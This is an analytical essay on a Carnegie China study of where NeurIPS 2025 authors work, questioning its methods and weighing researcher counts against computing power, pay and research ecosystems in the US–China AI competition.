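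NeurIPS authors are also a poor guide to who works at a particular company. About 36% of the US-based researchers in the Carnegie China sample earned their first degree in China. 凤凰网 reported that only 15% of GPT-5's contributors held any Chinese degree, while half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. GPT-5's contributors may include many non-researchers, which would explain part of the difference.

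### First degrees and online profiles

Using first degrees as a stand-in for nationality does not directly affect the main result, which counts researchers by where they work. A Chinese citizen with an American bachelor's degree who works in Shanghai still counts towards China's 41%. Mistakes about origin do affect the retention rates, the net gains and losses, and the 30-to-1 ratio.

The sample may contain too many students and too few experienced people, because Ma and Yang could include only people whose first degree they could find. The profiles are self-reported, as Stan notes. A student with a short career may list everything, while a senior scientist or company engineer may list only a current job.

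Outdated profiles are a bigger concern than false ones. Someone who finished a doctorate in Pittsburgh and then joined a laboratory in Beijing would appear to be in the United States until they updated their profile. The date of the information is also slightly uncertain. 虎嗅网 reported that the study looked at where the authors worked a year later. That can't be quite right, since Carnegie China published the study less than ten months after the conference. But if Ma and Yang collected the profiles in 2026, some of the workplaces they label 2025 may be jobs people started that year.

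### Counting students as workers

Doctoral students could change the result more than any of these errors. Ma and Yang probably count them as working where they study. They say they followed the earlier editions' method, and MacroPolo's 2019 analysis recorded where authors "study or work today". The sample of 2019 authors that the Carnegie Endowment later followed up also included students.

City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with about 30% in the West. These figures are for AI researchers in general, and the proportions at NeurIPS may differ. If they were the same, removing the students would leave about 2,100 of the tracked researchers in China and 2,460 in the United States, putting the United States back in first place.

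Even a modest difference in the share of students could change the result. If 30% of the tracked researchers in the United States are students, China loses its lead when more than 41% of its own are. If half of those in the United States are students, China's threshold rises to 58%.

Simply leaving students out would be wrong, because they do much of the research that NeurIPS publishes. But a student's location is a weaker guide to where a country's future workforce will be. The *China AI Atlas* of Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective shows how young the field is. Among Chinese-affiliated researchers who have published at the three main conferences since 2020, it finds 164 who appear to have finished doctorates in 2015 and 1,480 in 2025. The contrast is exaggerated, since many of the older graduates had stopped publishing by 2020. Even so, a large part of the group has not yet had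 to choose between staying abroad and returning to China.

### Chance and the untraced authors

Chance can't explain China's lead. The Information's more exact shares, 40.6% and 34.2%, put the gap at 6.4 points. If the 10,280 researchers were a random sample of all 25,677 authors, the standard error of that gap, the typical amount by which a sample misses the true value, would be

√{ [p + q − (p − q)²] ÷ n × (1 − n ÷ N) }

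where p and q are the two countries' shares, n is the size of the sample and N is the number of authors. The last part of the formula lowers the error because the sample already contains 40% of everyone. The result is 0.66 points, so the gap is nearly ten standard errors wide. Co-authors tend to work in the same country, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests, but even if all the authors of each paper did so, the gap would still be more than four standard errors.

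A large sample does not help, though, if the people missing from it differ from those in it. Ma and Yang traced 660 more researchers in China than in the United States, and 15,397 authors remain untraced. For the two countries to have equal totals, the United States would need 660 more of the untraced authors than China, a lead of 4.3 percentage points. If the two countries together employ three quarters of the untraced authors, as they do of the traced ones, the United States would need about 39.5% and China about 35%.

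*The Economist*'s analysis of the same conference suggests that a split like this is quite possible. According to *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026), Tulip英语小世界's Chinese-English reprint of the article, the magazine followed MacroPolo's approach and traced almost 4,000 authors from 600 randomly chosen papers. It found that 51% had started out in China.

If 51% of all the authors began in China, only about 47% of the untraced ones did. If the untraced authors are divided between countries in the same way as traced authors of the same origin, the United States leads China among them by about 4 points, almost exactly enough to draw level overall.

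*The Economist*'s figure has its own sampling error, probably around 3 points either way, because the authors came from only 600 papers. China would lead overall by about 3 points if the true share were 54%, and the United States would lead by about the same amount if it were 48%. The magazine's method also gives more weight to people who wrote several papers, since each paper is another chance to be selected.

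China also led in the chart of first authors that Xi Chunying discussed in July, which is some evidence that it would stay ahead in a complete count. But first authors are often the students on a paper, so the chart may favour the country with more students. A count by country of all the authors whose institutions AI World collected, with each person counted once, would show whether the untraced 60% differ from the rest.

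### The Economist's count by workplace

City AM, drawing on *The Economist*'s analysis, reported that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers are in China. This fits the magazine's other results. If 51% began in China and nearly 70% of them stayed, they would make up about 36% of the total, and the few researchers who arrive from other countries would account for the remaining percentage point.

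City AM did not give the American share, but China would be ahead if more than 26% of the researchers worked in third countries. In the Carnegie China sample, 25% did. The figure is probably a little higher in *The Economist*'s sample, because fewer of its researchers came from China. China would then lead by a point or two, which is too little to distinguish from a tie with a sample of 600 papers.

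Both analyses find that China now keeps nearly 70% of its own researchers. They differ more on how fast the supply of Chinese researchers is growing. Ma and Yang found that the share of researchers with first degrees from China rose 11 points between 2022 and 2025. The rise is only 4 points if MacroPolo's 47% for 2022 is compared with *The Economist*'s 51%, which came from a similar method.

On those figures, about two thirds of the growth in China's home-grown workforce since 2022 came from higher retention, compared with about half in the Carnegie China data. If those figures are right, the jobs and visa rules that affect where graduates go matter more than the study implies, and the expansion of Chinese universities matters less.

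### Counting the wider field

Digital Science counted active AI researchers and found a much larger lead for China, 51,000 to 14,000. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* summarises this as China having more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined.

Excluding people in education, at City AM's rates, would leave roughly 26,000 researchers in China and 10,000 in the United States, so student numbers alone do not explain China's lead. But a count of everyone active in the field has no test of quality comparable to acceptance at NeurIPS. It supports the claim that China has more AI researchers, but not that it has more of the best ones.

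Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni (2026) studied a still broader workforce in *Talent in, Talent out*, a report for the European think tank interface. They followed 1.6 million technical AI professionals from April 2024 to September 2025, using data from Revelio Labs, which collects public career profiles and job postings. They left China's domestic workforce out of the main analysis because too few people there use the websites Revelio Labs relies on. Their finding that the United States and India have the largest AI workforces is therefore not evidence against a Chinese lead.

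| Count | People included | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie China | NeurIPS 2025 authors with complete profiles | 40.6% | 34.2% |
| The Economist | Authors of 600 random NeurIPS 2025 papers | about 37% | not given by City AM |
| Digital Science | Active AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 |
| Interface | AI researchers and engineers with public career profiles | excluded | largest of the countries covered |

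How much AI talent India has depends heavily on the definition. Pal and colleagues found more than 207,000 AI professionals in Bengaluru alone, over twice as many as in any American city. Most of India's AI workforce writes software, analyses data or provides support, and the United States leads in the smaller category of AI researchers and engineers. Ma and Yang's sample includes fewer than 271 people in all of India. A government that wants to know whether its companies can find staff to build AI products would learn more from the interface figures than from a count of NeurIPS authors.

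The two studies partly agree on movement between countries. Pal and colleagues found that, for the first time in years, more AI talent moved from the United States to Europe than the other way. They also report that the share of US workers switching to a job abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. This fits Ma and Yang's finding that Europe has become slightly more attractive as a workplace.

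Pal and colleagues found that people trained in China make up a falling share of the AI workforce in several major centres outside China, whereas Ma and Yang found a rising share in the United States. These findings could both be true, because Pal and colleagues cover a year and a half and mostly count people in industry, while Ma and Yang compare conferences three years apart and include many academics. A fall that began in 2024 among company engineers might not yet be visible among NeurIPS authors.

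## Whether more researchers means leading in AI

Even if China employs more of the world's top AI researchers than the United States, it may not lead in AI, because building good models also requires chips, electricity and money. The introduction to Ma and Yang's study contains most of an argument that China should lead, though they do not claim that it does.

### From researchers to models

On the Carnegie Endowment page, Ma and Yang divide AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. They take the scheme from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and write that the United States and China have advantages in different layers. The competition is most visible in models, which they treat as a contest for talent, so the number of researchers becomes a way to judge who is ahead.

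This argument depends on the premise that a shortage of researchers limits progress on models more than a shortage of computing power or money does. Ma and Yang do not defend that premise. Researchers are essential, but adding more helps little if something else is scarcer, just as an airline short of aircraft gains little by hiring more pilots. The five layers themselves make the premise doubtful. Companies train models on the chips and infrastructure of the layers below, so competition over models is partly competition over those layers.

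Anyone who infers a national lead from the number of researchers also assumes that the benefits of research stay in the country where people do it. NeurIPS authors publish their work, so anyone can use it for free, including rival countries. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote the ResNet paper in Beijing, and 凤凰网 reports that its central idea has since spread into almost every generative AI model, naming ChatGPT, Gemini, AlphaGo and AlphaFold among the systems it influenced. American companies own all four. The country that hosts the researchers does still gain people who know how to do such work.

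### Who leads in each layer

In late 2026 the strongest public models are American. Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution on 12 November, that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months and that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China. (This is not the Dan Wang of Eurasia Group who commented on China's K visa.)

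The best open-weight models are Chinese. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, attributes this partly to American export controls, which limit what Chinese companies can do and have led China to concentrate on spreading cheap models that come close to the frontier. Rhodium expects this approach to work well alongside China's strengths in wireless networks and manufacturing, especially in developing countries that are building up their own industry.

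China may have other advantages outside AI models themselves. In *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid ‘structural challenges’*, Chow (2026) reported a University of Hong Kong academic's view that China's energy supply and industrial applications of AI could erode the American lead.

| Layer | Who is ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | China | Chow |
| Chips | United States, whose export controls constrain China | Rhodium Group |
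| Infrastructure | United States, with about seven times the computing capacity | Freedom Frequency |
| Models | United States at the frontier, China in cheap open-weight models | Freedom Frequency, Rhodium Group |
| Applications | United States in revenue, China in industrial uses | Freedom Frequency, Chow |

Ma and Yang connect their count of researchers to the models layer, where China trails the United States despite having more researchers. China's tracked workforce was only 19% larger than the American one in 2025, which makes the mismatch less surprising, but something must still be outweighing that advantage.

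### Why the larger workforce does not have the best models

#### Talent acts with a delay

China's AI research workforce outgrew that of the United States only recently. If the two countries' shares changed steadily between the 2022 and 2025 conferences, China moved ahead in early 2025, less than two years before Wang's article.

Careers develop more slowly than that. Yang Zhilin finished a doctorate in 2019, and his company, Moonshot AI, was showing its Kimi K3 model at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), which includes a photograph of the stand, described China as closing the technology gap with the United States eight days before Carnegie China published its study. This is consistent with researchers taking years to affect a country's AI, though better chips or cheaper training methods could also narrow the gap.

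When a returnee works with local scientists, the quality of their research, measured by citations, rises by about 8% in the first year and by roughly 15% three years later, according to the working paper on returning scientists that the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarises. If AI is similar to the sciences the paper covers, the people who had returned to China by 2025 will not have their full effect before about 2028.

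The delay between writing a paper and working on a leading Chinese model could be much shorter for young researchers, perhaps only months. In Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China’s Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom*, Yang Ling, an assistant professor at Peking University, says that many new doctoral graduates go straight into core work at large technology companies. Some start even earlier, since interns at ByteDance may take part directly in training models.

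#### Computing power matters more

A simple calculation shows how much weight the study's premise has to bear. Economists often model output as a product of inputs, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. With researchers and computing power as the only inputs, that gives

output = R^a × C^(1 − a)

where R is the number of researchers, C is computing power and a is a number between 0 and 1. The closer a is to 1, the more researchers matter.

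China has 1.19 times as many tracked researchers as the United States and, on Wang's estimate, about a seventh of the computing power. China's output would be higher only if a, the weight given to researchers, were above 0.92, making researchers about eleven times as important as computing power. Digital Science's much wider count, in which China leads by 3.6 to 1, lowers the threshold to 0.60. The formula is crude, because it treats all researchers as equally good and counts all computing power, though companies use much of theirs to serve customers instead of doing research. But China's 19% lead in researchers is very small compared with the United States' estimated lead of about 600% in computing power.

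Chinese employers' reasons for paying high salaries also suggest that computing power is the scarcer input. Yang Ling told Yicai Global that a single experiment can cost from several million to tens of millions of yuan, and that a top researcher earns a high salary by helping the company avoid futile ones. The founder of an AI start-up called an annual salary of several million yuan reasonable for someone who helps the company use its chips more efficiently. The recruiter's estimate that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pre-training also points to limited computing power.

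Wang goes further and treats talent as partly a result of leading. American laboratories earn more revenue, which lets them attract researchers from around the world. Chinese researchers come for the higher salaries, the computing power and the chance to work with other talented people. If Wang is right, counting researchers to find out who leads partly confuses cause and effect.

In Ma and Yang's data, the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States fell by a third between 2022 and 2025, even though American companies already had better models and more chips. Those advantages still attract people, but they did not stop most Chinese graduates from working in China.

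#### The strongest researchers work for American companies

A company can build a model near the frontier with a few hundred researchers. DeepSeek credits 356 on its seven main papers. If Ma and Yang's shares hold for all 25,677 NeurIPS authors, about 10,400 of them work in China and 8,800 in the United States, enough for about 29 teams of that size in China and 25 in the United States. Both countries therefore have plenty of authors, so if a lack of people limits progress, the shortage must be of exceptional researchers.

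Employers distinguish sharply between exceptional researchers and graduates with basic AI skills. China Money Network's *China’s AI Talent Race* (2026) cites a Eurasia Group analyst on this difference in demand, which a headcount does not measure.

The claim that the exceptional people are mostly in American companies is harder to support. The best-known examples come from 凤凰网, which reports that Kaiming He is now a distinguished scientist at Google DeepMind as well as a professor at MIT. It also mentions an OpenAI livestream in April 2026, after which social media users remarked that at least half of the young Asian researchers around Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, were of Chinese descent. These examples show that American companies employ talented Chinese researchers, but not that Chinese companies have fewer of them. More than half of DeepSeek's credited researchers had never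 held a foreign affiliation, so a Chinese company can find people good enough to come within months of the frontier without hiring them from abroad.

#### Telling the explanations apart

Computing power is the best supported of the three explanations, because the American advantage is so large and Chinese employers act as if it matters. A delay is also likely and could be contributing at the same time. The claim about a few exceptional people is plausible but rests mostly on anecdote.

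The next few years should help show which explanation is right. If talent takes time to have an effect, the American lead should shrink even if the United States keeps seven times as much computing power as China. If computing power is decisive, the lead should depend on the supply of chips, and would narrow fastest if Washington loosened export controls or Chinese chips improved. If a few hundred people matter most, the lead could change soon after some of them moved, with no visible change in the share of researchers working in each country.

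### The two research ecosystems

A country's research ecosystem is the universities, companies, funding, pay, computing power and immigration rules that together determine where researchers train and work. The study's ranking of institutions seems to show China's ecosystem overtaking America's, with Peking University in first place instead of Google.

The ranking is a poor guide to who builds the best models. Wang still names Google DeepMind among the three American laboratories that lead their Chinese counterparts. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, are not in the top ten, and neither are DeepSeek and Moonshot. As universities have filled the top of the list, it has become a better guide to where people learn to do and publish research, and a worse one to where companies turn research into frontier models.

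Universities and companies are also less separate than they appear in a ranking. ByteDance's Beijing headquarters are less than 10 kilometres from Peking University, and Yang Ling told Yicai Global that many of the university's postgraduates have interned at ByteDance, some with important roles in research teams. A paper by a Peking University student may therefore reflect work that ByteDance pays for. Kaiming He's two posts similarly link a university and a company in the United States. A start-up founder in the Yicai article expects Chinese universities to move even closer to industry, because those that do not will struggle to get research funding.

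#### Pay and shares in China

Doctoral graduates from top laboratories at Peking University and Tsinghua can earn several million yuan a year in cash, shares and options, according to Yicai Global. Yicai converts this to millions of US dollars, which is too high, since five million yuan is about $700,000. Some people with only a master's degree can earn thousands of yuan a day.

Packages of this size help explain why graduates stay, but the boom may not last. Yang Ling expects the shortage to ease within five years as universities produce more graduates, companies train their own staff and the industry grows more slowly. More capable people could replace even today's most sought-after graduates in a couple of years. If pay falls, more researchers might look abroad unless China finds other ways to keep them.

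The value of options also depends on what a company is eventually worth. 凤凰网's *美媒最新研究报告称2030年中国将在8大关键产业领先全球* (2026), an article on a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, reports that intense price competition among Chinese AI companies will delay their profits. American companies can make far more revenue, and the rewards there can be very large. The chipmaker AMD recently bought Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs for $8.2 billion, according to 凤凰网.

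#### Researchers who return

A growing share of Chinese researchers who study abroad now return home. *The Economist* analysed NeurIPS authors and found that 28% of those with graduate degrees from abroad had returned by 2025, compared with 12% in 2019. In June, *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) described returning researchers as reshaping companies and the global balance of talent.

Returnees are still a small part of China's workforce. Given the magazine's retention figure of nearly 70%, they would make up no more than about 18% of the Chinese-origin researchers in China, even if everyone who took a graduate degree there had stayed. Most of China's growth has therefore come from people who never left. *The number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad* (Udesky, 2026) reported a similar pattern for science in general, finding that most of China's elite scientists have spent their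 whole careers in the country and that the number with foreign training is falling.

Returnees probably matter more than their numbers suggest. Times Higher Education reports that they are often among the strongest researchers, and that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left senior American posts for China in 2026, though not all of them work on AI. The working paper summarised by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions found that returnees improved the work of local collaborators, even those who already had co-authors abroad. It also found that one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a gain of about 17% in citation-based quality among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. This second result is a correlation, and institutions that were already improving may find it easier to attract returnees.

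If people who work abroad bring back knowledge that papers and distant co-authors do not supply, both countries lose when fewer people move. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (June 2026) covers the contest over researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. ChinaTechNews's digest of that article, *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), quotes Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, who expects that famous researchers, founders and executives will still be able to cross borders, but that students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs will find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, meaning the know-how that people acquire by working together.

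If a student stays in Beijing instead of going to California, the student's later papers count for China, and China's share rises. The study's headcount cannot measure the loss of what the student might have learned in California, or of what a laboratory there might have learned from the student.

#### America's dependence on foreign-trained staff

Most of the tracked researchers in the American ecosystem took their first degrees elsewhere, so it does not pay for their early education, and its advantage lies in what it offers them afterwards. According to Wang, the process reinforces itself because better models bring in revenue, which pays for the salaries and computing power that attract the people who build the next models.

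The United States is vulnerable to anything that interrupts this supply of researchers, which China can partly withhold. China's weakness is its need for chips from an industry that American export controls affect, which lets the United States withhold some of the supply.

### Who cites the study, and what the forecasts rest on

*Nature* cited the study in October, according to 凤凰网, for the rise in China's retention rate, which doesn't show that China leads in AI.

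Much of the other commentary does not draw on the study. The articles by CNA, Liu and Chow appeared in June, three months before it, and Associated Press also published too early to use it. Yicai Global's article on pay came out two weeks after the study but does not mention it. These articles independently support the idea that China is growing stronger, but they do not support Ma and Yang's figures.

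On 28 October, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg, published the most ambitious forecast. Analysts led by Francis Chan predicted that by 2030 China would lead in eight of 17 key industries, including large language models, and at least be competitive in the rest. 凤凰网 condensed this into the headline *彭博行业研究：中国AI大模型将在2030年引领全球* (2026), which means "Bloomberg Intelligence: China's large AI models will lead the world in 2030".

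The forecast is more cautious than the headline. Chan and colleagues expect the two countries to lead AI together, with neither likely to become fully dominant, and think American models may keep a slight edge at the frontier. They expect China to narrow the gap in semiconductors without becoming fully self-sufficient. If China can lead the language-model industry without having the best model, "lead" must mean something else, most likely providing cheap, widely used AI. The analysts say China's expertise in optimising software positions it well to do this.

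Neither of 凤凰网's two articles on the forecast of Chinese leadership mentions the Carnegie study or any count of researchers. 凤凰网 calls China's research and development spending, which has caught up with America's, the foundation of the whole prediction. As 凤凰网 presents it, the forecast therefore depends more on spending than on the number of researchers.

Having more researchers may still help a country lead in AI. According to Ma and Yang, some of the NeurIPS authors work on making models cheaper to run, compressing them and transferring knowledge between them, while others work on making them more capable. If China's authors mostly do the first kind of work, its larger workforce would help it lead in low-cost AI but do little to give it the most capable model. Carnegie China could check this by sorting the papers in its sample by subject.

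### If AI systems do the research

Yang Ling told Yicai Global that Codex, OpenAI's coding system, can already do the work of junior programmers, and that in future only the very best people "will remain critical". Yang was talking about jobs in AI companies, but the same reasoning applies to a count of NeurIPS authors. If AI systems take over routine coding and experiments, the thousands of authors who mainly do that work will add less to a country's strength, and the few who choose the right problems will add more.

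AI systems also need computing power, which would shift the advantage towards the country that has more of it. Suppose the research AI systems do is proportional to a country's computing power, and the United States has seven times as much as China. Once AI systems in the United States did the work of 770 researchers, equal to only 22% of the American researchers Ma and Yang tracked, those in China would do the work of 110. Adding these to the tracked researchers gives each country a total of 4,284, eliminating China's lead. If AI systems did as much research as all the tracked researchers in the United States, the American total would be 50% higher than the Chinese one.

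More efficient Chinese models would change this only a little. If they needed half as much computing power for the same research, AI systems would have to add 26% to the American workforce instead of 22% to erase China's lead.
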